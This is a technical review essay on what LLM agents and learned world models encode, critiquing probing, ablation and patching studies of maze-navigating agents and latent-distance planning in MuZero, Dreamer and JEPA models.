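Another approach is to remove information from a language-model agent and see when its performance suffers. Such agents usually receive the full history of their actions and observations at every step. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) replaces this history with a short written summary. A small program updates the summary after each step, using only the previous summary, the last action and the new observation. The agent, which runs on OpenAI's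 GPT-5.6 Luna, is otherwise unchanged.

The team found these programs by having a language model propose and revise them, favouring short summaries among those that preserved at least 90% of the agent's success in training. They ran a separate search for each of ten kinds of task, set in simulated households and science laboratories. On 254 new problems, the agent succeeded about 82% of the time with the summaries and 80% with the full history, a difference that could be due to chance. The summaries cut the average input by up to 71%. When the agent instead received only a record of its most recent steps, matched in length to the summaries, its success rate was 10 percentage points lower, so it mattered which information the agent kept.

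The summaries show what information was enough for this agent, but because they were text, they can't show what the model's activations contain. For one household task, the summary recorded the agent's location, the places it had searched, where the target was, what the agent was carrying and which stage of the task it had reached. For a classification task, the summary was closer to a small model of the world, with a list of objects and their locations. In two tasks, the search found nothing much better than keeping a long stretch of recent history.

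The team then hid one group of fields at a time from the agent while the program kept updating the full summary. Hiding any of seven of the eight groups lowered success. Some of the results were:

| Hidden group | Change in success, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Progress and control | −36.1 |
| Memory of what the agent has explored | −29.1 |
| Knowledge of objects and containers | −15.5 |
| Current location | −5.2 |
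| Target or goal | +0.5 |

Hiding the goal made no measurable difference because the prompt already stated it. Hiding the location may have mattered little because other fields could have revealed it. The groups also appeared in different sets of tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. But the effect of hiding progress is hard to dismiss. In a task that involved cleaning an object and putting it away, an agent without the record of which objects were already clean kept cleaning the same one until it ran out of steps, and success fell from 73% to 4%.

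How often the agent mentioned a field was a poor guide to its importance. In the household tasks, only 2.4% of the agent's references to its summary were to progress and control, while 22.8% were to the target. Share of variance is a similarly poor guide to which features matter in a network's activations.

The summaries omitted much of the world, as expected from a search that favoured short ones, but they kept geometry when it was useful. In a longer task, where the agent had to find an object in one of nine connected rooms, the program used the agent's moves to track its position and heading, and recorded where the agent had last seen the target.

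## What does a language-model agent represent as it crosses a grid?

Chittepu and colleagues studied their agent through the text it received. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal et al., ICML 2026) instead decodes a map of a maze from the activations of a language model navigating it. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the map is coarse and preserves "task-relevant" information about the agent's position and the goal. The evidence for a coarse map is fairly good, but the evidence that task relevance shaped it is much weaker.

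### An agent that sees the whole maze

The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At each step it receives the whole grid as text, with one symbol per cell and numbered rows and columns. Its task is to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it replies with up, down, left or right. Nothing is hidden, so the agent doesn't need to explore or remember, and researchers can compute the best moves exactly.

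The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, with wall densities from 0 (a single open room) to 1 (a maze without loops). The team made ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density and ran the agent ten times on each. They set its reasoning effort to "low" because otherwise it couldn't finish reasoning about the largest, densest grids, even with 10,000 tokens.

The agent chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% on 15×15 grids. Walls made more difference than grid size, with accuracy falling from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the agent doesn't seem to depend on a particular orientation.

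### Reading the grid from three tokens

The team recorded activations at the three formatting tokens that close the prompt and open the model's reply, just before the model begins to reason. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and classified the cell as agent, goal, wall or open floor. A fifth label marked positions outside the smaller grids, so one probe could be used for every grid size. The team ran the probe on each cell in turn to produce the decoded map.

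A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units labelled about 70% of cells correctly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* gives the probe's best result as 75.7%, on 11×11 grids, and the linear probe's accuracy "in the same setting" as 39.1%. The chart on the paper's conference poster instead gives 74.7% and 31.6% for 11×11 grids, and shows 39.1% as the linear probe's result on 15×15 grids. The gap is large either way, and the team infers that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. But the gap is weak evidence of nonlinear encoding, because a linear probe that receives coordinates as plain numbers can't reproduce most maze layouts, whatever the activations contain.

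The poster also breaks the nonlinear probe's results down by label.

| Grid | Goal recall | Goal precision | Agent recall | Agent precision | Wall recall | Wall precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 99% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 83% | 83% |
| 9×9 | 93% | 18% | 99% | 13% | 71% | 85% |
| 11×11 | 83% | 15% | 85% | 21% | 68% | 87% |
| 13×13 | 94% | 9% | 71% | 18% | 69% | 78% |
| 15×15 | 87% | 7% | 72% | 12% | 67% | 74% |

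The team emphasises the probe's high recall for the goal and the agent, and its lower recall for walls. However, the probe's precision for the goal is much lower than its recall. Each grid has only one goal, so recall divided by precision gives the average number of cells that the probe labels "goal". The probe labels a patch around the goal, averaging about three cells on a 7×7 grid and 12 on a 15×15 grid.

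The high recall comes partly from rebalancing the training data, as in the earlier example with one goal cell among 225. Recall also depends on the probe, even when the agent's activations are the same. In a test reported in the appendix, the team trained a separate probe for each grid size. Precision for the agent and goal rose, but recall fell substantially on grids of 11×11 and larger.

A better measure is the distance from the true goal to the cell to which the probe assigns the highest probability. That cell was the goal about 80% of the time on 7×7 grids, but only 20% of the time on 15×15 grids. Even on the larger grids, it was on average less than two horizontal or vertical steps from the goal, whereas two cells picked at random from the interior of a 15×15 grid are about 8.6 steps apart. Unless the goals tended to be in predictable places, the activations therefore seem to contain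 approximate information about where the goal is.

### How much of the map is just the outer wall?

Every grid has a wall around its edge, which a probe can label without any information about the particular maze. The reported recall for walls combines outer and inner walls, but recall for each can be roughly estimated.

A standard maze without loops on an 11×11 grid has 40 outer wall cells and 32 inner ones. If the number of inner wall cells rises in proportion to density, the average grid of this size has 16 inner wall cells. A probe that found every outer wall cell and no inner ones would then have a recall of 40/56, or 71%.

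| Grid | Outer wall cells | Inner wall cells, average | Recall from the outer wall alone | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 24 | 4 | 86% | 83% |
| 9×9 | 32 | 9 | 78% | 71% |
| 11×11 | 40 | 16 | 71% | 68% |
| 13×13 | 48 | 25 | 66% | 69% |
| 15×15 | 56 | 36 | 61% | 67% |

The match is close, so the reported recall is compatible with a probe that recovers almost no information about the inside of the maze. The probe may instead have found some inner walls and missed some outer ones, and only separate recall figures for inner and outer walls could settle that. The wall counts are estimates, but they are probably about right, because combining them with the reported recall for each label reproduces the probe's overall accuracy to within a percentage point at every size.

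The overall accuracy is also weak evidence of a map. On an average 11×11 grid, labelling the edge "wall" and everything else "open" would be right for about 85% of cells, ten percentage points better than the nonlinear probe. The probe scores lower because its balanced training improves detection of the agent and the goal at the expense of accuracy on the more common labels. Beyond the layout of an empty room, the probe mainly recovers the approximate locations of the agent and the goal.

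So the team may have been generous in calling the result a coarse map of the environment. They also claim, more specifically, that the probed activations encode more about the agent and the goal than about the wall layout. That claim looks stronger if the wall recall comes mostly from the edge, but it covers only three tokens, and the agent can use others.

### What changes after the model reasons

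The team also probed the activations at the end of the model's reasoning, just before its answer. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%. They suggest that the model shifts from representing general features of the environment towards representing the information it needs to choose an action.

The breakdown complicates this.

| Label | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
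|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 68% | 68% | 87% | 75% |
| Open floor | 81% | 51% | 74% | 72% |
| Agent | 85% | 55% | 21% | 5% |
| Goal | 83% | 56% | 15% | 4% |

Nearly all of the 15-point fall comes from open-floor cells, since the agent and the goal take up only two cells in each grid. After reasoning, the probe labelled about 14 cells "goal", compared with five or six before, and still missed the real goal 44% of the time.

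Recall for the goal fell by 27 points and recall for walls didn't change, whereas we might expect the walls to fade and the goal to stay if the model were discarding what it didn't need. One explanation is that the probe could still identify the outer wall from its coordinates but had less information about everything else. The team's account could also fit the result, because an agent that has already chosen its move no longer needs the goal's position. But then "task-relevant" means the goal before reasoning and the action after it, and it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the account.

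Distance to the goal, by contrast, became easier to decode after reasoning. The team trained probes to predict the number of steps on the shortest path to the goal. The nonlinear probe's average error fell from 3.16 steps before reasoning to 2.67 after, and the linear probe's fell from 3.40 to 3.13. But the probes explained only 36% to 47% of the variance, and some of that could come from grid size, because larger grids have longer routes. Because there was one goal and no other rewards, the probes also can't distinguish distance from value.

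### Do the agent's mistakes make sense on its own map?

An agent might make a bad move because it isn't pursuing the goal, or because it is wrong about where the goal is. To tell these two causes apart, the team computed the best moves on the decoded map at every step and compared them with the agent's actual moves. On that map, they placed the agent and the goal each at the location the probe scored highest.

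Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded one. The team concludes that inaccurate beliefs explain a substantial share of the agent's failures, and that these failures needn't mean it lacks a goal.

That is a reasonable idea, but the true grid explains the agent's behaviour better than the decoded map does. On average, 86.9% of its moves were optimal on the true grid. If the decoded map were what the agent believed, and the agent acted on its beliefs, the order should be the other way round. The team suggests that picking a single cell for each location loses some of the uncertainty in the map. The agent may also be using information about the maze that isn't in the decoded map at all. (The paper also says that about 84% of moves were optimal on both maps,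 which can't be right as defined, because only 82.5% were optimal on the decoded one.)

The 57.9% figure is also hard to interpret, because an error by the probe can make a wrong move look optimal by chance. Suppose the goal is due north across open floor, so that only "up" is optimal, and the agent goes right. If the probe places the goal one cell too far east, "right" becomes optimal too, and the mistake counts as explained. Yet the agent might have represented the goal's position correctly and moved right for some other reason. A fair baseline would shift the agent and the goal on the true grid by random errors as large as the probe's, then count how many mistakes those shifts explain.

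The decoded map accounted for 88.4% of mistakes in grids with a few inner walls (density 0.2), but only 37.4% in full mazes, where the agent made the most mistakes. This difference would be expected if the decoded map lacks most inner walls. In an open room, a blurred goal is enough to explain a wrong turn, but in a maze the best move depends on walls that the probe didn't find.

The poster extends the analysis by using up to ten likely positions for the agent and the goal from the probe's output. More moves then count as optimal, which the poster presents as the maps explaining more of the agent's behaviour. But adding candidates can only make the test easier to pass. With several possible goals on different sides of the agent, almost any move is optimal for one of them. The paper describes a similar evaluation, which accepts every combination of cells labelled "agent" and "goal", as "rather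 loose".

### Decoding the next ten moves

The team then asked whether the activations contain a plan. They trained a small transformer on 3,000 runs to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same three tokens. It had to predict all ten at once so that it couldn't work out later moves from earlier predictions.

Predictions of the next move were correct 40.3% of the time before reasoning and 53.9% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy on longer sequences fell after reasoning. The first four moves were all predicted correctly in 13% of runs before reasoning and 9% after, and the first five in 6% and 3%. The team interprets this as a shift from a longer plan to the immediate action.

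Random guessing, which gets four moves right only 0.4% of the time, is an easy baseline for both figures to beat because paths tend to continue in a straight line. If the agent went straight on at 70% of steps, a decoder that predicted the next move with 40.3% accuracy and then repeated it would get the first four right about 14% of the time (0.403 × 0.7³). That is close to the reported result, so the agent need not have represented a plan to produce it. The decoder also estimated path length to within one step in at least half the runs, but this isn't very demanding either, since the paths averaged just under five steps.

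The decoder recovered the model's move only 53.9% of the time, even though the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning. The probability it assigned to its chosen action was close to 1, which is why the team measured its uncertainty by repeating runs instead. The model probably doesn't need to store its decision in these three tokens, because it can attend to its written reasoning when it writes the action.

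### The walls may be somewhere else

The model could also leave the walls in the prompt and look them up as it reasons about each move, because every wall has its own token there and a transformer can attend to any earlier token. Li and colleagues found something similar in REPLACE. The last position held little information about most objects, but the words naming those objects still encoded their locations.

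The agent's behaviour suggests it uses information about the walls. In a maze without loops, exactly one of the four moves is optimal in any cell, and the agent picked it about two thirds of the time. That would be hard to do with only a rough idea of the goal's direction. So weak encoding of walls at the probed tokens doesn't mean the model ignores the walls.

It also isn't clear that walls are less relevant to the task. A wall on the direct route to the goal changes the best move, while a wall in a far corner usually doesn't. If relevance shaped the map, walls near the route should be easier to decode than walls elsewhere. The team could check this with its existing probes.

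The agent and the goal may also be easier to find for a simpler reason. Each has a symbol that appears exactly once in the grid, whereas the wall symbol appears dozens of times, and the prompt's worked example states the coordinates of both the agent and the goal. Locating one unusual symbol takes much less information than recording the whole layout, and a model trained on text might do it for any symbol that stands out. In this grid, the conspicuous but irrelevant object described earlier would be a third unique symbol with no function.

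### A key with nothing to open

The team had almost exactly this control in another experiment, but used it only to study behaviour. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. Another set had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

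Non-optimal moves made up less than 3% of the total, so the 75% describes relatively few moves. A random step would also go towards the key about half the time, since every step on a grid takes the agent either closer to it or further away. The prompt may have contributed too, because it explained at length how keys and doors work and told the agent that it needs the key to open a door.

In a third set, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key. With about 100 pairs of runs, that is a difference of roughly four runs, which could easily be chance. To show that the key attracted the agent, one would also need to know how often it took the same route without the key.

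Together, the results suggest that an object can influence this agent because it resembles something useful, even when it has no use. An agent like this might mark keys in its activations wherever they appear because it associates them with being useful, even when the current task doesn't need them. The paper's probes have no label for keys, so they don't test this. The code page for *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* lists saved activations from the grids with a key and a door, but only recorded runs from the grids with a key and no door. Someone could extract the missing activations from those runs and test whether the key is easier to locate when there is a door for it to open.

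### Swapping one maze's activations into another

The probing results don't show that the model uses the decoded map. To test whether it does, the team used activation patching on pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in a few cells and had no optimal first move in common. They replaced activations from one grid with those from the other at four places: the whole grid, only the cells that differed, the tokens before reasoning, and the tokens after it. They patched in both directions at an early, a middle and a late layer.

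Patching a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 runs. These runs cover 19 pairs of grids if the team tested each pair at every combination of place, layer and direction. Patching also didn't change the move in 144 control runs, where both grids required the same move, so the procedure didn't simply disrupt the model. Patching all layers at once always changed the move.

The team concludes that the information behind the agent's choice is spread across layers, which fits the results. Replacing activations at the tokens before reasoning did not change what the agent did. This is not surprising, because the model can still read the original grid while it reasons. But the team decoded its maps of the agent's supposed beliefs from the middle layer at those tokens, so the study provides no causal evidence that the decoded map guides the agent. The team leaves establishing causal links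 to future work. By contrast, Bush and colleagues could change the Sokoban agent's plan by changing the activations that represented it.

A useful next step would be to patch only the three tokens before reasoning, at every layer. If the agent then headed for the other grid's goal even though its prompt still contained the original grid, that would show that those tokens do affect where it goes.

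In the appendices, the team compared layers and found that the middle one gave the most accurate map, although the early one already contained information about the goal. They also compared the general probe with probes for each grid size, and tested the distance and path-length predictions described above. The paper includes no comparison with an untrained copy of the model, no random control labels, and no irrelevant object for the probe to find, so it is unclear how much of the decoded map comes from what the model learned.

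### Mazes in fog

All of these results come from grids that the agent can see completely. The team had also planned to use partly hidden grids, where the agent sees only nearby cells and cells stay visible once seen, but dropped them because the models performed so badly. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its path for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Neither more reasoning effort nor adding its earlier reasoning to the conversation helped. GPT-5.1-Thinking, which the team calls a frontier model, also retraced its steps and entered known dead ends, though it didn't try to walk through walls. The models seemed to focus on their current position and hardly consider where they had been.

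These were preliminary tests, and the paper reports no success rates for them. They are also out of date as evidence about the best models. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for a much newer OpenAI model on unfamiliar interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore to work out both the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels when it used the second set-up at its highest reasoning effort.

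This doesn't settle how Astra would do in a fogged maze, because the tasks are too different. The agent in the maze knows the rules and what it is looking for, and has to remember a layout it sees piece by piece, whereas most of the difficulty in the games is discovering how things work. ARC Prize also notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. Still, a model that explores this efficiently is not limited to thinking about its current position, so the team's remark about frontier models shouldn't be applied to models from late 2026.

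Astra's notes recorded coordinates, the positions of objects and how they interact, and unfinished plans. One line gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction it was facing, and that it was carrying nothing. The notes combine layout with goal-relevant state, much as the summaries that Chittepu and colleagues found do. But they include only what the model wrote down, and its activations may hold a different mixture.

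## What do learned world models preserve, and can they be planned with?

Any map of a maze inside GPT-OSS-20B is a by-product of learning from text, because OpenAI didn't train the model to keep one. People who build world models have more control over what the latent state preserves, because they choose what it has to predict. Some models predict what the agent will see, some predict rewards and values, and some predict only their own next latent state. But a planner also has to be able to use what the latent state preserves. Some recent models encode an agent's position almost perfectly, yet often fail to guide the agent to the far side of a room.

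### Three training objectives

In all these models, an encoder turns the observation oₜ into a latent state zₜ, and a dynamics network predicts the next latent state from zₜ and the agent's action. The designs differ in what the predictions are compared with during training.

The Dreamer systems, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, reconstruct observations. A decoder turns each latent state back into an image, and the loss in simple form is

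L = Σ [ ‖ôₜ − oₜ‖² + (r̂ₜ − rₜ)² + βDₜ ],

where hats mark predictions and r is the reward. Dₜ measures how far the latent state predicted in advance is from the one computed after seeing the image, and β sets its weight. The agent then learns its policy from imagined experience.

This loss favors latent states that retain anything visible, but it weights things by size, not importance. In a 96×96-pixel image, a 3×3-pixel hazard covers about 0.1% of the area, while a patterned floor might cover half. He and colleagues argue that models of this kind often waste capacity on irrelevant details. Kim agrees that this is a problem when capacity is limited, but adds that reconstruction can help when a task requires geometric information.

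MuZero has no decoder. It predicts rewards, values and its own choice of moves several steps ahead, and its loss is

L = Σₖ [ ℓ(r̂ₖ, rₖ) + ℓ(v̂ₖ, vₖ) + ℓ(p̂ₖ, pₖ) ],

where ℓ is a measure of error and k counts imagined steps. The target vₖ is an estimate of the return based on later rewards, and pₖ is the distribution over moves that MuZero's search produced. This is value equivalence in practice, since the model never has to predict what the agent will see.

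A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts neither images nor rewards. Its loss is

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λR(z).

Without the term R, the encoder could collapse, giving every image the same code. Prediction would then be perfect, but the model would be useless because the code would carry no information about the image. LeWorldModel, a JEPA that Lucas Maes and colleagues released in 2026, prevents collapse by projecting the latent states onto many random directions and penalising departures from a bell curve along each one.

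Suppose the stove in the kitchen example visibly glows when hot, but no reward depends on it. The table shows why training on each objective would or would not lead the latent state to encode the glow.

| What the model predicts | Reason to record the glow |
|---|---|
| Observations and rewards (Dreamer) | The glow is in the image, so leaving it out increases the error in proportion to its size |
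| Rewards, values and moves (MuZero) | None |
| The next latent state (JEPA) | The glow is easy to predict and helps to spread the latent states out, but other features could do the same |

### How MuZero stretches a simple world

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to reach the top. The true state is just the car's position and velocity, so the team could plot it as a flat grid and see where each point ended up in MuZero's latent space. Each latent state had only four numbers, which they reduced to three for plotting.

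MuZero had largely recovered the grid, although its loss had no term for position or velocity. The recovered grid was distorted, however. Low-value and high-value states are often neighbours on the true grid, because a small difference in speed can decide whether the car gets over the top or rolls back and needs another swing. In the latent space, these states were far apart. Task-relevant salience describes this kind of enlargement, in which a small physical difference with large consequences takes up more of the latent space.

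De Vries and colleagues attribute the separation to dynamics, since the car can't move directly from the low-value state to its high-value neighbour. They also point out that MountainCar has one starting region and one goal, so states a few moves apart tend to have similar values. The plots therefore can't show whether MuZero organised its latent space by value or by how the car can move. A version with two goals of different worth would help distinguish these explanations. The evidence is also visual, and the team didn't measure how much the space had stretched.

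They also compared two ways of following the same successful drive. In one, the encoder processed each real observation. In the other, it processed only the first, and the dynamics network predicted the later latent states. The predicted path went through a completely different region of the latent space, although the two paths should coincide. MuZero's loss doesn't require them to match as long as the predicted rewards, values and moves are right. A probe trained on encoded observations could therefore misread the states the agent predicts while planning.

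### Where MuZero's model stops being reliable

He and colleagues found that MuZero predicts values poorly for unfamiliar policies by testing 30 agents trained on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 30 on the spacecraft game Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From states the agents reached in play, the team had each agent's model predict the total reward for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other games, then compared the predictions with the true totals. In all three games, the errors grew as the sequences became less likely under the agent's own policy.

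Early models also gave very inaccurate values for the policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits how much planning can help, because an agent can't find a better policy by searching a model that gives the wrong value for that policy.

MuZero normally uses a learned policy to direct its search towards promising moves. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than planning with the true rules. For these tests, they also replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random play inside the model, to test the model itself. They conclude that the learned policy both saves time and keeps the search where the model is accurate.

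Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, tried to see what MuZero's latent states contain by training a decoder alongside it on 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games (Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong). For recent positions, the decoder reconstructed the stones in the board games accurately, but it left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. It did worse on positions from early in training, which the finished agent would rarely meet. In those, it added stones that weren't there and left out bricks and ghosts.

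MuZero's Breakout agent probably tracks the ball in some way, since it averaged 359 points, which would be very hard otherwise. Drawing the ball barely reduces the decoder's loss because the ball covers so few pixels. The accurately decoded stones are also weak evidence about what MuZero's usual objective preserves, as the decoder's loss helped to train the encoder. In Breakout, changing the weights of the additional losses greatly affected how clear the pictures were, but the scores stayed between 331 and 384 with no consistent trend, so good play evidently doesn't need a latent state that produces clear pictures.

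The pictures got worse as MuZero predicted further ahead, especially in the Atari games. MuZero could still plan because its search averages many value estimates, which cancels some of their errors. More search improved play in both board games, but performance fell in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the search reached thousands of simulations per move.

These studies suggest that a code shaped by one task is most accurate in the situations that the agent's own behaviour on that task produces. Other learned models also do worse on unfamiliar data, and neither study compared MuZero with a Dreamer model or a JEPA. He and colleagues suggest that a richer training signal might help the model generalise better from little data, but they didn't test this. Neither study gave the trained model a new goal, which could be harder still because the latent state might have dropped the information that the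 new reward depends on.

### Planning towards a picture of the goal

Because a JEPA doesn't predict rewards, a planner needs another way to judge its imagined futures. The usual method is to give the model an image of the goal and look for actions whose predicted final latent state ẑ_T is close to the latent state of that image:

cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖².

LeWorldModel's planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, samples new sequences around those, and repeats the process 30 times. It then carries out the first part of the resulting sequence and plans again.

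This works only if states that are close in the latent space are also only a few moves apart. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in TwoRoom, where an agent moves between two rooms joined by a doorway. Each goal was a state that the agent in the training data had reached 25, 50 or 75 steps after the starting state. LeWorldModel succeeded 91% of the time at 25 steps, 66% at 50 and 27% at 75. Whenever it failed, the agent got stuck far from the goal.

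In one example, latent distance closely tracked path length within 12 pixels of the goal (rank correlation 0.91), but not over the whole environment (−0.17). Some regions far from the goal had a smaller latent distance to it than everything around them, so the planner steered the agent into them and couldn't get it out.

The latent states still contained the agent's position. Methods that rely only on which latent states are neighbours recovered a good map of both rooms, while methods that preserve overall straight-line distances folded the rooms on top of each other. Similarly, a rolled-up paper map still shows where everything is, but two towns that are far apart along the paper may be almost touching in a straight line through the air.

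The team therefore linked latent states from the training data to their nearest neighbours and used the length of the shortest path through these links as the cost. Without any retraining, success rose to 99.8%, 100% and 94.6% at the three distances. They also tested both costs with a perfect simulator in place of the learned dynamics. For the most distant goals, planning still succeeded only 19% of the time with the original cost, but 100% with the new one, so the problem was the cost rather than the model's predictions.

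The improvement was smaller in tasks where a robot has to make contact with an object. For the most distant goals, success rose from 35% to 51% for moving a cube and from 13% to 28% for pushing a T-shaped block. You et al. suggest that the same action can have very different effects in states that look almost the same. For example, a gripper can lift a cube it is holding but not one a few millimetres away.

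### How much of the problem is the wall?

In TwoRoom, latent distance fails only partly because it ignores the wall between the rooms. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) finds a similar problem with walls in a U-shaped maze, where a position just across a wall from the goal can look similar to the goal and so have a misleadingly low cost.

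Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, compared three cost functions in a reproduction of LeWorldModel, again without retraining the model. The first was the squared distance between latent states. The second was the straight-line distance between positions that a linear probe decoded from those states. The third was the output of a small network that Singh trained to predict how many steps apart two recorded images were. The table gives success on 50 goals 100 steps away, for Singh's model and for the original team's released weights.

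| Cost | Correlation with straight-line distance | Extra cost for crossing the wall | Success, Singh's model | Success, released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.43 | −4% | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | 0% | 88% | 70% |
| Predicted number of steps | 0.82 | 24% | 98% | 34% |

The extra cost is estimated by comparing pairs of positions that are the same straight-line distance apart, some in the same room and some on opposite sides of the wall. Planning with the straight-line distance between decoded positions raised success from 26% to 88%, even though that distance ignores the wall. Most of the original failures therefore came from latent distance being a poor measure of even straight-line distance. Latent distance stopped rising once positions were about 80 units apart and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could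 look like progress. Predicting the number of steps raised success by another 10 percentage points, which is consistent with the planner also needing to account for the wall, but that gain is only five of the 50 episodes.

The ranking reversed on the released weights, where the simpler linear probe was more robust than the step-predicting network. These weights gave less accurate predictions, and the network did badly on imagined latent states because they differed from the encoded images it had learned from. It reached only 34% even after Singh trained it on imagined states as well. Its poor performance on these states is a practical consequence of the gap that de Vries and colleagues saw between MuZero's encoded and imagined paths.

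Singh's study covers one very simple environment, with one training run for each model, but You and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, though their remedy was different. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) also found that latent distance was a poor guide to the remaining path in TwoRoom, and that a learned value function gave most planners near-perfect success at 25 steps.

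Success rates from different papers aren't directly comparable, even for the same model in the same rooms. In an earlier paper, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), Singh found two sets of test conditions in the material released with LeWorldModel. The released weights scored 84% when the goal was 25 steps away and the agent had 50 steps to reach it, but 14% when the goal was 100 steps away and the agent had 150. Predicting the next latent state accurately didn't guarantee success. With distant goals, the two most accurate of three models finished further from the goal, on average, than an agent choosing actions at random.

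### Distances that depend on direction

A measure of path length that has to be the same in both directions can mislead a planner, even if it is otherwise perfect. Euclidean latent distance has this limitation, and so does the graph from You and colleagues, because its links have no direction.

A quasimetric is a distance that meets every condition for a metric except symmetry, so d(x, y) and d(y, x) may differ.

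Suppose the agent can step from room A into room B through a one-way door, but has to walk 12 steps around the building to get back. Then d(A, B) = 1 and d(B, A) = 12. A symmetric distance must use one number for both trips. The number with the smallest squared error is 6.5, which overstates the trip to B and understates the trip back by 5.5 steps each. If there is no way back, d(B, A) is infinite, and no finite symmetric distance can describe both trips.

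The smallest number of steps from one state to another is always a quasimetric, provided the distance may be infinite when no route exists. It is also closely related to value. If the agent pays 1 for every step until it reaches the goal, and the discount is γ, then under the best policy a state d steps away has the value

V = −(1 + γ + ⋯ + γᵈ⁻¹) = −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ).

A state's value therefore falls as its distance from the goal grows, so researchers can train a latent distance and use its negative as the value function.

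### Training latent distance to match the cost of a journey

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, did this in January 2026. They define the value of state s for goal g as

V(s, g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖,

where E is the encoder, and train the encoder so that this number satisfies the Bellman equation for the cost of 1 per step. For each recorded move from s to s′, they compare V(s, g) with −1 + γV(s′, g). The goals are states from the recorded journeys, so the latent space has to serve many destinations instead of one.

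Because the journeys came from an agent moving at random, ordinary averaging would teach the encoder how long a random walk takes to reach the goal. The team therefore used expectile regression, a squared error that penalises underestimates of value much more than overestimates. This pushes the estimates towards the best moves in the data. In another version, they replaced Euclidean distance with a quasimetric.

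The models were tested on 200 layouts of a room divided by a wall with a door, using an agent that took small or large steps, and on 80 mazes whose layouts weren't in the training data.

| How the team trained the encoder | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting latent states, without a goal cost | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Goal cost, Euclidean distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
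| Goal cost, quasimetric distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Goal cost, quasimetric distance, plus prediction | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The quasimetric version did best in all three settings. With small steps, its advantage over the ordinary JEPA is convincing, but in the mazes the advantage is about seven successes out of 80 and could be chance. Training the encoder on the goal cost alone and then fitting the dynamics worked better than combining the losses, though Destrade and colleagues don't establish why.

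The results also don't show that direction mattered. The quasimetric version did better in the wall environment even though every trip there is just as long in reverse. The team suggests that a quasimetric lets the network express more. This could help because Euclidean distance can't reproduce every set of path lengths. For example, if four cells A, B, C and D form a ring, then A and C are two steps apart, and B and D are each one step from both. In Euclidean space, B and D would both have to be at the midpoint between A and C. But B and D should be two steps apart, so no Euclidean space can hold this map without distortion, however many dimensions it has.

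The method is also less reliable for distant goals. Training samples only a few of the many possible distant pairs, and discounting makes the differences between their costs small. If γ is 0.98, one extra step changes the cost by about 0.82 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by less than 0.02 when it is 200 steps away. Errors in the learned distance can easily hide a difference that small.

Destrade and colleagues warn that their method is biased in random environments, because its lopsided error favours lucky outcomes as well as good moves. Suppose a slippery shortcut takes two steps half the time and 20 steps the other half, while a safe path always takes eight. The shortcut takes 11 steps on average, so the agent should take the safe path. But if the loss penalises values that are too low nine times as heavily as values that are too high, the learned estimate for the shortcut is only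 3.8 steps, ignoring discounting, so the agent would choose the shortcut. The team expects models trained on prediction to handle randomness better, but they didn't test this.

### Learning distance from the order of events

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, use a simpler signal. If a recorded journey passes through state i and later through state j, they train a directed cost d(zᵢ, zⱼ) to equal the number of steps between them, j − i. States from different recordings should be at least a minimum distance apart. The cost is the sum of a symmetric distance and a part that depends on direction,

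d(x, y) = ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ + maxₖ max(0, gₖ(x) − gₖ(y)),

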